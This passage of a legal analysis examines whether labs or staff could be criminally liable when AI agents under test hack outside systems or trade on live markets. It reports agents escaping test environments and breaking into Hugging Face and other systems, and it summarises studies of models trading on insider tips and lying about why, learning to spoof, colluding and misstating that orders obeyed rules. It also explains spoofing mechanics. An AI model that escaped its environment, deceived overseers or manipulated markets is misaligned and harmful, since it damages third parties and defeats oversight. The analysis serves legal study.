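Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". Bailey no longer speaks for the department, but his opinion is useful because prosecutors must consult the computer-crime section before bringing a CFAA charge. He was also unsure that amending the statute would help, since laws of this kind are supposed to be technology neutral.

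Ryan Calo, the law professor who doubted that a criminal case over Hugging Face would succeed, expects later incidents to be easier to litigate. He told AFP that showing that a lab could have anticipated a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". But that would show only that the incident was foreseeable, which is a matter for negligence. Elimu Kajunju goes further, describing a repeated hack as "knowing", although he conceded to Johnson that applying the CFAA would be complicated.

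Even if a repeated intrusion counted as knowing, it might not count as intentional. The statute uses "knowingly" for access in (a)(1) and (a)(4), which deal with national secrets and fraud, but "intentionally" in (a)(2), (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C). A defence lawyer would argue that Congress used different words because it meant different things.

Kajunju's view is more persuasive for very large evaluations. Suppose a lab has learned that one agent in a thousand breaks into a stranger's computer, and it launches 10,000 agents without fixing the fault. If the agents act independently, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. The lab would be practically certain that a break-in would occur, though it would not know which agent would commit it or whose computer would be affected. The example is realistic in scale, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands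 of agents in the July evaluation, but nobody has published a comparable rate for that test.

Criminal law generally does not treat statistical certainty of this kind as knowledge. For example, a construction company may be almost sure that some worker will die over decades of building, but it does not knowingly kill that worker. The comparison is less helpful to a lab that has left a known fault unrepaired, because the lab's near-certainty comes from a specific defect and not from the ordinary dangers of an accepted activity.

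### The United Kingdom, Australia and California

The table below compares the CFAA with the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, Part 10.7 of Australia's Criminal Code, and the criminal provisions of California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA, Penal Code section 502).

| Offence | State of mind about the access or act | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Intention to access without authorisation or beyond it | No harm required |
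| CFAA (a)(5)(A), transmitting harmful code | Knowledge of the transmission | Intention to cause damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intention to access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intention to access without authorisation | None required |
| UK section 1, unauthorised access | Intention to secure access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | No harm required |
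| UK section 3, impairing a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness |
| UK section 3ZA, serious damage | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | Intention or recklessness about serious damage |
| Australia section 477.1, access to commit a serious offence | Knowledge that the access is unauthorised | Intention to commit or facilitate the serious offence |
| Australia section 477.2, modifying data | Knowledge that the modification is unauthorised | Recklessness about impairing data |
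| Australia section 477.3, impairing electronic communication | Knowledge that the impairment is unauthorised | None beyond that knowledge |
| Australia section 478.1, restricted data | Intention to cause access or modification, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | No harm required |
| California 502(c)(2), taking or copying data | Knowing access, without permission | No damage required |
| California 502(c)(4), altering or damaging data | Knowing access, without permission | None stated separately |
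| California 502(c)(7), accessing a computer | Knowingly accessing it, or causing access to it, without permission | No harm required |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Hugging Face attack exposed a possible gap in UK law, because section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 may not apply to a company that recklessly releases a system capable of causing harm. Sections 3 and 3ZA do not close the gap because, although they cover a person who causes an act as well as one who performs it, they still require knowledge that the act is unauthorised. Section 3ZA also applies only to serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, so it could cover an attack on a hospital but not an ordinary theft of data.

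Australian law makes it easier to connect the human to the agent's act. Under section 476.2 of the Criminal Code, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting the agent probably does. The prosecution must then prove knowledge rather than recklessness, the Code's default fault element, because these offences specify their own. This would explain why a charge over the Medicare portal would be difficult, since OpenAI's staff apparently did not know what the agent was doing.

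California's wording is the most favourable to Kajunju's argument. Section 502(c)(7) covers a person who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be accessed without permission, and does not use the word "intentionally". If a state prosecutor could prove that a lab was practically certain its agents would enter strangers' computers, the prosecutor could argue that the lab knowingly caused the access.

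### One escape in three versions

Suppose an engineer starts a hacking evaluation of an AI agent in a test environment that her team has checked carefully. The agent discovers a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplies its software packages and uses the flaw to reach the internet. The agent then breaks into a hospital's network, copies patient records and alters a configuration file.

The events match the physical elements of several offences. The agent obtained information from a protected computer and impaired the integrity of a system, and the hospital will have to pay for the clean-up. But the engineer didn't intend the access or know about it, so no offence in the table is realistically arguable against her. The same would be true if she had carelessly left the network online, as apparently happened in the first three Anthropic cases, because negligence isn't enough for any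 of these offences.

In the second version, the lab has found out about the hospital and traced the escape to the flaw, which will take a month to repair. The engineer starts another run without waiting, and an agent enters a second hospital's systems by the same route. She has probably been reckless, so a prosecutor might charge her under (a)(5)(B) on the theory that Cohen and colleagues propose. The charge should still fail if she hoped the agent would stay inside the test environment.

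If every recent run had ended in a break-in, however, she would have been practically certain of another. The most promising charge would then be under section 502(c)(7) of the California code. A charge under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code would also be arguable, because the Code treats people as intending a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. English juries may find intention where a defendant knew that a result was virtually certain, so section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act could also apply.

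OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July only partly fits this version, because OpenAI had blocked the weaknesses it knew about and the agents got out through a different one. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "the predictable result" of OpenAI's internal culture, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right, this would support a finding of negligence and perhaps recklessness, but it would not show that anybody intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

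In the third version, the engineer deliberately leaves the connection open, and the result depends on why. If she wants the agent to download software and relies on its instructions to keep it away from other people's computers, she intends it to use the internet but not to break in. Her legal position is then close to the one in the second version, though her recklessness is easier to prove.

If she leaves the connection open because she wants the agent to practise on real hospitals, the access is intentional. In the United States, charges under (a)(2) and (a)(5)(C) become arguable, as does a charge under (a)(5)(B) if she is aware of a serious risk of damage. A manager who agreed to the plan could be charged with conspiracy, and both could be charged with attempt if the hospital's defences kept the agent out. Charges would also be arguable under sections 1 and 3 of the UK Act, sections 477.2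 and 478.1 of the Australian Code and all three Californian offences in the table. A charge under section 3ZA of the UK Act would be arguable if she recognised a risk of serious harm to patients and disregarded it without justification.

In a harder case between these two, the engineer strongly suspects that the agent is entering strangers' systems and avoids reading the logs so that she can deny knowing. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the U.S. Supreme Court treated such wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge. The defendant must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Merely failing to monitor an evaluation would not be enough.

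According to Johnson, nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or the other leading labs directed or asked agents to hack anyone in the 2026 incidents, or even suggested it. How a company acquires knowledge or intention when its employees know different things is a separate question.

### Criminal investigations so far

As of the start of December 2026, neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have announced that it had opened or declined a criminal case over these intrusions. The FBI knew about the Hugging Face attack, and Reuters reported that it learned of the attack before OpenAI noticed what its agents had done, according to Business Standard's *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had communicated with law enforcement, as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that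 may usually take weeks*. Such contact does not show that OpenAI is a suspect, but the lack of an announcement does not mean the company is safe from prosecution, because federal investigations are often secret and prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges.

The known American inquiries are not criminal. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation in August into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer-protection laws. In September, Senator Josh Hawley began a congressional inquiry and called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*), but that is not a legal finding of recklessness.

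California's lawsuit is civil too, but it may bring a court closer to deciding whether an intrusion by a model counts as hacking. The state's Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, and *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI allowed agents to access third-party systems without authorisation.

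The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had begun no investigation or prosecution over the OpenAI incident because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The police therefore had not assessed whether an offence occurred. Head Topics states that the agent broke no current law, which is plausible given the knowledge requirement, but it cites no ruling by a court or prosecutor.

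The Australian government wants to change the law for future cases. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident. Head Topics reports that two government departments will work with the police on options for criminal penalties, including a separate offence of failing to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The Home Affairs Minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue they "did not know the computer was loaded". A failure-to-prevent offence could apply to the engineer in the second version without proof that she intended or knew of the break-in, but its scope is still undecided. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, it has so far committed only to considering criminal reform for "serious misconduct".

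## Whether a trading test can amount to market manipulation

A test that sends a model's orders only to a simulated market cannot amount to market manipulation, because no real trader sees them. This includes paper trading, where the model sees real prices but its orders never reach an exchange. Once orders reach a live market, market-abuse law applies in full, and parts of it are easier to breach than the hacking offences. Regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom can penalise a misleading order without proving that anyone meant to mislead, while the main American rules require intention or recklessness.

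### The conduct these laws forbid

Market manipulation means giving other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price, or holding a price at an artificial level. One form is spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone fills them. Spoofing works because exchanges display waiting orders in an order book, which traders use to judge where the price is heading.

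Suppose the order book for a share shows orders to buy 1,000 shares at $9.99 and to sell 1,000 at $10.01. A trader who wants 100 shares places an order to buy them at $9.98. She then places orders to sell 4,000 shares at $10.01, although she does not want to sell any. The book now shows orders to buy 1,100 shares and to sell 5,000, so other traders expect the price to fall. The buyers at $9.99 withdraw, somebody sells her the 100 shares at $9.98, and she cancels her sell orders. If she then places large buy orders that she does not want filled, and sells her 100 shares at $10.02 when the price rises, she makes $4. Software can repeat this thousands of times.

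Wash trading means trading with oneself, which makes a market look busier than it is. Insider dealing means trading on important information that the public does not have. In collusion, competitors coordinate when they should be competing, for example by keeping their prices high.

### What each law requires

The table sets out the main rules on manipulation.

| Rule | Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
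| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | A series of transactions in a security that creates apparent activity or moves the price | Purpose of inducing others to buy or sell |
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 10(b), with SEC Rule 10b-5 | Manipulation or deception connected with buying or selling a security | Intention to deceive or manipulate; appeal courts generally also accept severe recklessness |
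| US Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Bids or offers on a futures exchange or similar market | Intention, when placing the order, to cancel it before execution |
| CFTC Rule 180.1 | Manipulation or deception connected with futures, swaps or commodities | Intention or recklessness |
| EU and UK Market Abuse Regulation, article 12(1)(a) | Orders or trades that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, or that fix an artificial price | None stated |

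The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and other derivatives. The specific ban on spoofing does not cover ordinary share trading, so the SEC must rely on the more general provisions.

The EU and the UK have separate but very similar versions of the Market Abuse Regulation. Each covers financial instruments traded on its own markets, wherever the trader is, so a lab in California can breach either. A trader has a defence if it can show that it had legitimate reasons for an order and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. Both versions are administrative law. Criminal charges for manipulation in the EU and the UK generally require intention, as in the United States.

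These differences could produce opposite results from the same test. Suppose a lab gives an agent a live account and tells it to make money from shares in London and futures in Chicago. The agent starts placing large sell orders and cancelling them as soon as its small buy orders go through, and nobody at the lab notices. If the orders count as the lab's own, the London orders probably breach the UK regulation, because they gave a misleading signal about supply. The Chicago orders probably do not breach the spoofing ban, because no human intended to cancel them. If staff had noticed the pattern and left the agent running for another week, the CFTC could argue recklessness under Rule 180.1.

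US and EU rules on insider dealing differ in a similar way. Under section 10(b), the US government must show that the trader knowingly or recklessly used the information in breach of a duty, such as an employee's duty to an employer. EU law does not require a breach of duty. It presumes that anyone who trades a share while holding inside information about it has used that information, although the trader can rebut this. A lab should therefore be careful about connecting a trading agent to a system that holds customers' confidential documents.

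Competition law, which covers most collusion, usually requires an agreement or at least deliberate coordination between separate businesses. If one lab runs all the agents in a test, there may be no second business to coordinate with. The agents' combined orders could still count as market manipulation by a single trader.

### How a court read intention from a program

American prosecutors have already proved a trader's intent partly from the design of his software. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, written by Judge Ripple (2017), a federal appeals court upheld Coscia's conviction for spoofing and commodities fraud, for which he had been sentenced to three years in prison. It was the first federal conviction for spoofing, and Coscia also settled with the CFTC and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Ever Federal Spoofing Conviction*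 (2017).

For about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia traded with two programs he had commissioned. They used much the same method as the trader in the example above. In one copper trade, the programs sold five contracts at a price Coscia had pushed up. They then displayed orders to sell 184 more, bought five back at a lower price and cancelled the rest, all in about two-thirds of a second. He repeated the process tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

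The programs' designer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as another trader filled part of a large order or all of the small ones. The trading records matched this design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61 per cent of Coscia's small orders but only 0.08 per cent of his large ones. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, compared with 0.9 to 2.6 times for other traders.

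Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have traded on them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders. The court answered that a lawful trader cancels because of something that happens after placing the order, whereas Coscia never meant his large orders to be filled. A high cancellation rate alone would not have proved this, but the jury could infer it from the statistics together with the program's settings and the designer's testimony.

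### What models have done in simulated markets

None of the following experiments touched a real market.

In the best-known test of insider dealing, run in 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 trade shares in a simulation and gave it an insider tip. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), the model acted on the tip more often than not, although it had been told that management would be unhappy if such trading came to light. When the researchers asked about inside information, it gave a different reason for the trade more than 80 per cent of the time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for current models. The result still matters for a live test, because a supervisor who believes a false explanation will not know that anything is wrong.

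Models can also learn to spoof without being told to. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) describes a simulation in which a program learned to trade by trial and error, with profit as its only goal. It spoofed whenever it could place and cancel orders freely. In another simulation, a model learned to spoof and to disguise this as market making, the legitimate business of continuously offering both to buy and to sell.

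Recent language models behaved better in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), though their tasks were lawful. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 simulated sessions, where they had to either buy a fixed quantity cheaply or act as market makers. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert. All the alerts were for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded with one of its own older orders. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without any controls, but a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced this to 2 of 30. Haiku did it in only 3 of 240. An accidental self-match looks like a wash trade but lacks the purpose that American law generally requires.

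The researchers also asked Sonnet to design spoofing strategies that would evade surveillance, and it refused in all 240 rounds. They used a single prompt and did not reword it after the refusals, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a more subtle request.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models obey explicit trading rules, such as daily price limits, bans on short selling and caps on position size. Each model started with $100,000 and made 30 trading decisions over ten simulated days. GPT-6 Astra broke a rule in 8.0 per cent of the orders it submitted, Claude Fable in 11.5 per cent and Kimi K3 in 11.8 per cent. The simulator blocked all of these orders. Astra's lower rate partly reflects caution, since it submitted no orders in about 42 per cent of sessions. Most of the violations were breaches of trading limits rather than attempts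 to deceive anybody, so the figures do not measure a tendency to manipulate markets.

Collusion is harder to measure, because high prices do not prove coordination. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel holds together only if its members punish cheating. To test for this, they copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to undercut its rival for a single period, and compared the rival's behaviour in the copy and the original.

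When a rival cheated by cutting its price in a pricing game, simple learning programs punished it by cutting their own price 1.3 times as much. In a trading market, similar programs traded almost as little as a cartel would, but they did not react to cheating. Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the pricing game without extra training, and only one punished cheating. Most of the others that reached cartel-like results followed crude rules that ignored the market.

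*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises a related result by Dou and colleagues, whose trading programs earned collusive profits without agreement or communication. One cause was that the programs shared learning biases. Competition law would be hard to apply to this conduct, even on a live market, because there was no agreement.

Messages between agents would give a claimant more evidence. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more as sellers when they could message each other. If two companies ran a live test together and their agents exchanged messages about prices, a competition authority would ask for those messages first. Either company might sincerely say that it knew nothing about them, as with the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July.

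### Proving intention with a trained model

Nobody writes a cancellation rule for a trained model, so a prosecutor would have no direct equivalent of Coscia's program settings. The closest substitute is the lab's instructions to the model. One of the goals Luo and colleagues set was to make a profit while avoiding detection. That goal is harmless in a simulator, but on a live account it would be about as damaging to the lab as the request for a decoy was to Coscia.

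An instruction merely to maximise profit is much weaker evidence, because most traders have the same aim. It may still contribute to a finding of recklessness. In *ReguSim*, all three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Rejections were also more common with an aggressive persona than with a conservative one (14.6 per cent of Astra's orders, against 3.2 per cent). The sessions used different price paths, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

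The lab's training reward could also be evidence. If it gave the model points when small orders were filled and deducted points whenever another trader filled a large one, it would reproduce the logic of Coscia's programs, and the engineer who designed it would have to explain why. A reward for profit alone would not show that anyone wanted the model to spoof, even if it learned to. But a lab that knows of the simulations described by Kurshan and colleagues can hardly claim that it never considered the possibility.

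Logs record what the model did and would allow the same statistical comparisons as in *Coscia*. However, a pattern of orders does not establish intent, as Nandi and colleagues acknowledge about their own alerts.

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what the model will do, and the reasoning cannot show what a human at the lab knew unless someone read it. In one session that Luo and colleagues recorded, an older DeepSeek model noted that a share had risen 15.4 per cent, past the 10 per cent daily limit. It then tried to sell at that price while stating that the order complied with every rule. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

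An expert witness might get stronger evidence by rerunning the model. The witness could adapt Tran and Yu's method for studying collusion to spoofing by copying a saved market, filling the small order in only one copy, and checking whether the model cancels its large orders there. If it did so consistently, the test would show how the model behaves almost as clearly as reading Coscia's code did for his program. The prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at the lab knew about this behaviour or wanted it.

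### Contests with real money

Some public tests already let models trade with real money. The best known is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000. When the season ended on 3 November 2025, Qwen3 MAX had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, while the other four had each lost between about 42 and 59 per cent, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

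The next season moved to US technology stocks, with eight models and four contests. Each model had $10,000 per contest, and together they lost about a third of their capital, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 made a profit in all four contests and won the season with an average gain of 12 per cent, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025). In one contest, Grok made 158 trades while Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 under identical instructions.

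The contests ranked models by profit, so the results do not show whether any of the trading was abusive. Legally, the contests are very different from the simulations because every order was real and came from an account that somebody owned. Orders from a $10,000 account are unlikely to move the share price of a large technology company. This lowers the risk but does not remove it, because a spoofing conviction does not require proof that the price moved, and the Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that are only likely to mislead.

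Self-matching is probably a more realistic problem for such contests than spoofing. If one organiser owns all the accounts and eight models trade the same few stocks, one model may buy what another is selling, and the organiser would then have traded with itself. An American regulator would have to show that this was deliberate, but a European one could start by asking whether the trades gave a false impression of activity.

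### Faulty software on the live market

A firm can lose large sums through automated trading even when no one suspects it of manipulation. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a large American broker lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because it made a mistake when installing software. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

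In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one of the servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held old code that had not been used since 2003, and the new type of order accidentally reactivated it. The old code originally stopped sending orders once a customer's request was complete, but Knight moved that function in 2005 and never retested the old code.

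Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. After the opening, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a malfunctioning system, so its staff tried to fix the problem while the orders continued. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for more than half the trading.

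The SEC did not accuse Knight of manipulation. It found that the firm had breached the rules on short selling and Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond set financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC described the violations as wilful, which here means only that the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know it was breaking a rule.

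An earlier incident at Knight was even closer to an AI test that reaches a live system. In October 2011, the firm used test data for a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC later criticised the firm for acting only to prevent the same problem from recurring, without asking whether its controls were adequate in general. A regulator could similarly criticise the limited repairs OpenAI made before it resumed testing in July 2026.

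### Rules on testing trading software

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, often called RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to test their algorithms in an environment separate from the one they trade in. Before a firm deploys or substantially changes an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, does not contribute to disorderly trading and can cope with stressed markets. When the algorithm goes live, the firm must set limits on things such as the number and value of its orders. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once and must monitor its trading for signs of manipulation. The UK kept a version of these rules when it left the EU.

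The American market access rule requires brokers to have automatic checks on both their customers' orders and their own, just before the orders reach an exchange. It does not require a separate test environment.

An AI lab is usually neither a broker nor an investment firm, so neither set of rules would normally bind it directly. But it needs a broker to reach the market, and the broker has to control the lab's orders to protect itself. These controls matter more now that, as Nandi and colleagues note, some brokers let customers' AI agents place and cancel orders. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has told firms that their existing obligations apply when they use generative AI, and CFTC staff took the same position in a December 2024 advisory. *Coscia* and the Knight case concerned conventional software, so they apply to a trained model only by analogy.

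A broker's checks alone do not make a live test safe. In *TradeGauntlet*, a check on the size of each order could reject one order for 60 lots but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. A limit on their total size closed that gap, but automated searches still found spoofing-like strategies that set off none of the researchers' alerts. A detector trained on similar strategies caught them in all 2,400 test sessions. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate market maker, and it might miss a strategy unlike those it was trained on.

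## When the offence becomes the company's or an employee's

Speaking to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer incidents. Johnson reported that Ohm thought the result would amount to a confession. The reports cover most of what a prosecutor would have to prove about a human hacker.

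Under current American law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This rule is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". An AI agent is not an employee and cannot commit an offence, so the company is not criminally liable for what the agent does. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the principle that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". It gives the example of a small securities firm whose agent trades when the human traders are unavailable. If the agent breaks the law overnight, the firm may have no employee who intended anything unlawful.

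Ohm acknowledged this difficulty, telling the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit the use of hacking laws, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

Some lawyers argue that an agent is only a tool, so its user is responsible for whatever it does. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. This would stop a lab from blaming its agent as an independent wrongdoer. But it does not establish that the lab had a guilty mind, because people can use a tool without knowing what it is doing.

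### Finding the guilty mind among the staff

A prosecutor would start with what individual employees knew and wanted. Suppose an engineer sends an agent into a hospital's network to get more realistic test results. She has committed a hacking offence, and so has the lab, because she was doing her job and trying to benefit her employer. American courts have convicted companies even when the employee disobeyed company policy, so a written ban on attacking outsiders might not protect the lab. If she chose the hospital because of a private grudge, she alone would probably be liable.

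An employee's recklessness can make the lab liable only if recklessness is enough to break the rule in question. It is enough under the CFTC's Rule 180.1 on market manipulation, but the federal hacking offences require intentional access.

A court could also attribute an employee's wilful blindness to the lab. For example, the head of an evaluation team might hear that agents are almost certainly entering strangers' computers and order staff to switch off the network logs. Because the law treats wilful blindness as knowledge, evidence of it would help a prosecutor more under California's hacking law than under the federal offences.

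In larger labs, each employee may know only part of what happened. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) allows a prosecutor to combine some of that knowledge. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The bank did not file the reports that the law required for these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, and an appeal court approved that instruction. Otherwise, a company could avoid knowing about an offence by dividing the work into small enough pieces.

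In a hacking evaluation, one employee might know that an agent was connected to a certain internet address, another that the address belonged to a hospital, and a third that the hospital had never agreed to a test. Together they know that the agent has unauthorised access. The court in *Bank of New England* combined what employees knew but not what they intended. It looked separately for evidence that the bank had wilfully broken the law, and found it partly in the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties. In a 2010 civil fraud case, another appeal court refused to let a jury add up what innocent employees knew to find that their company had acted knowingly.

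Pooling employees' knowledge would therefore add little to a hacking case against OpenAI on the public facts. Together, the things its staff noticed between May and early July amount to knowledge of a serious risk. But pooling cannot create knowledge that no employee had, and nobody has shown that any employee knew about the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening.

Under a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is guilty if the act would have been an offence had they performed it directly. The usual example is a smuggler who hides drugs in an unsuspecting traveller's suitcase. The wording suits AI agents well, because the test is whether the act would have been an offence if a person had performed it, so it does not matter that the agent cannot commit one. But the defendant must have caused the act wilfully, so the statute does not cover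 an agent's escape that nobody wanted.

The statute might be more useful against a lab that misled an external evaluator. If a manager wanted the agent to attack outsiders and told the evaluator's staff that the test environment was sealed, knowing it was online, the manager would be guilty even though the staff were innocent. None of the accounts of the Anthropic and Meta incidents alleges anything like this.

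### The United Kingdom and Australia

English courts could traditionally convict a company of an offence requiring a guilty mind only if the person at fault was its "directing mind and will", usually a director or someone equally senior. Large companies were hard to convict because their directors rarely handled the details. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added a rule that a company is guilty if a senior manager commits the offence while acting within the scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole company or a substantial part of it. The head of a lab's evaluation department might qualify, but an engineer who starts individual runs would not.

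The 2023 rule applied to economic crimes such as fraud, not to hacking. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed extending it to all offences. By August 2026, Tech Policy Press was describing the senior-manager rule as England's general test, which suggests that the extension had taken effect. The extension's starting date matters for the 2026 incidents because a court would not normally apply it to earlier conduct. Under either version, the senior manager must have committed the offence. A manager who foolishly approved a poorly isolated test environment, without knowing that an agent would enter anyone's computer, would not make the lab guilty under the Computer Misuse Act.

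The 2023 Act also makes a large organisation guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Prosecutors don't have to prove that a senior manager was guilty of this failure-to-prevent offence, but a human or another legal person must still have committed the fraud. The offence would therefore apply if an employee used a test agent to lie to real investors for the lab's benefit, but not if the agent lied without anyone's knowledge. Hacking is not among the frauds it covers.

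Under Part 2.5 of Australia's federal Criminal Code, a physical act by any employee within the scope of the job can count as the company's. The company then has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it expressly or tacitly authorised or permitted the offence. A prosecutor can prove this through the conduct of the board or a senior manager, or by showing either that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the law or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

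Relying on a lab's culture could help a prosecutor where responsibility is spread across the lab. If staff had learned that managers would accept break-ins to get good test results, and that anyone who reported one was only told to finish the run, an Australian court could find that the lab had tacitly permitted the next break-in. California's attorney general similarly blames the Hugging Face attack on an OpenAI culture that put growth ahead of safety. But a general preference for growth would not be enough in Australia, where the culture must relate to breaking the particular law. Prosecutors have rarely used the provision, so it is unclear how much evidence a court would require.

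The table applies these rules to hacking offences, assuming that the UK extension is in force.

| What happened in the lab | United States | United Kingdom | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior engineer deliberately sends the agent into a stranger's computer to improve the results | Company probably guilty | Company probably not guilty | Company guilty only if its leaders or culture permitted the offence |
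| A senior manager orders the intrusion | Company guilty | Company guilty | Company guilty unless it proves due diligence |
| Several employees each know part of the facts, and none intends an intrusion | Pooled knowledge arguable, but intention missing | Company not guilty | Pooling does not prove knowledge or intention |
| Staff learn that managers tolerate repeated intrusions | Company guilty only if an employee had the required intention or knowledge | Company guilty only if a senior manager committed the offence | Company's guilt arguable through its culture |

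### Treating the program's knowledge as its programmer's

Courts have occasionally had to decide whose knowledge counts when a computer program acts. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the knowledge of the person who wrote the program. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there with a program designed by one of B2C2's directors. The program used a built-in price of 10 bitcoin for one ether whenever the exchange had too few orders to calculate a realistic price. In 2017, a fault at Quoine removed most orders from the exchange, and B2C2's program sold ether to other customers' accounts for about 250 times the market price.

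Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that the buyers were making a mistake. The programs had traded without human involvement, so the court asked what the director had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The majority found that he had not foreseen that anyone would trade at that price by mistake, and B2C2 won.

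The court could treat the director's knowledge as the program's because the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and did only what he had programmed it to do. The trial judge had suggested that the law might need to develop differently for an artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

The rule is hard to apply to a trained model. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to attack Hugging Face, and the engineers who trained the models could not have predicted each step by reading their code. Many people shape a model, including those who choose the training data, design the rewards and write the test prompts. A court could examine what each of them knew, but there may be no single programmer whose state of mind matches the model's behaviour. *Quoine* is also a contract case from Singapore, so an American or English criminal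 court would not have to follow it.

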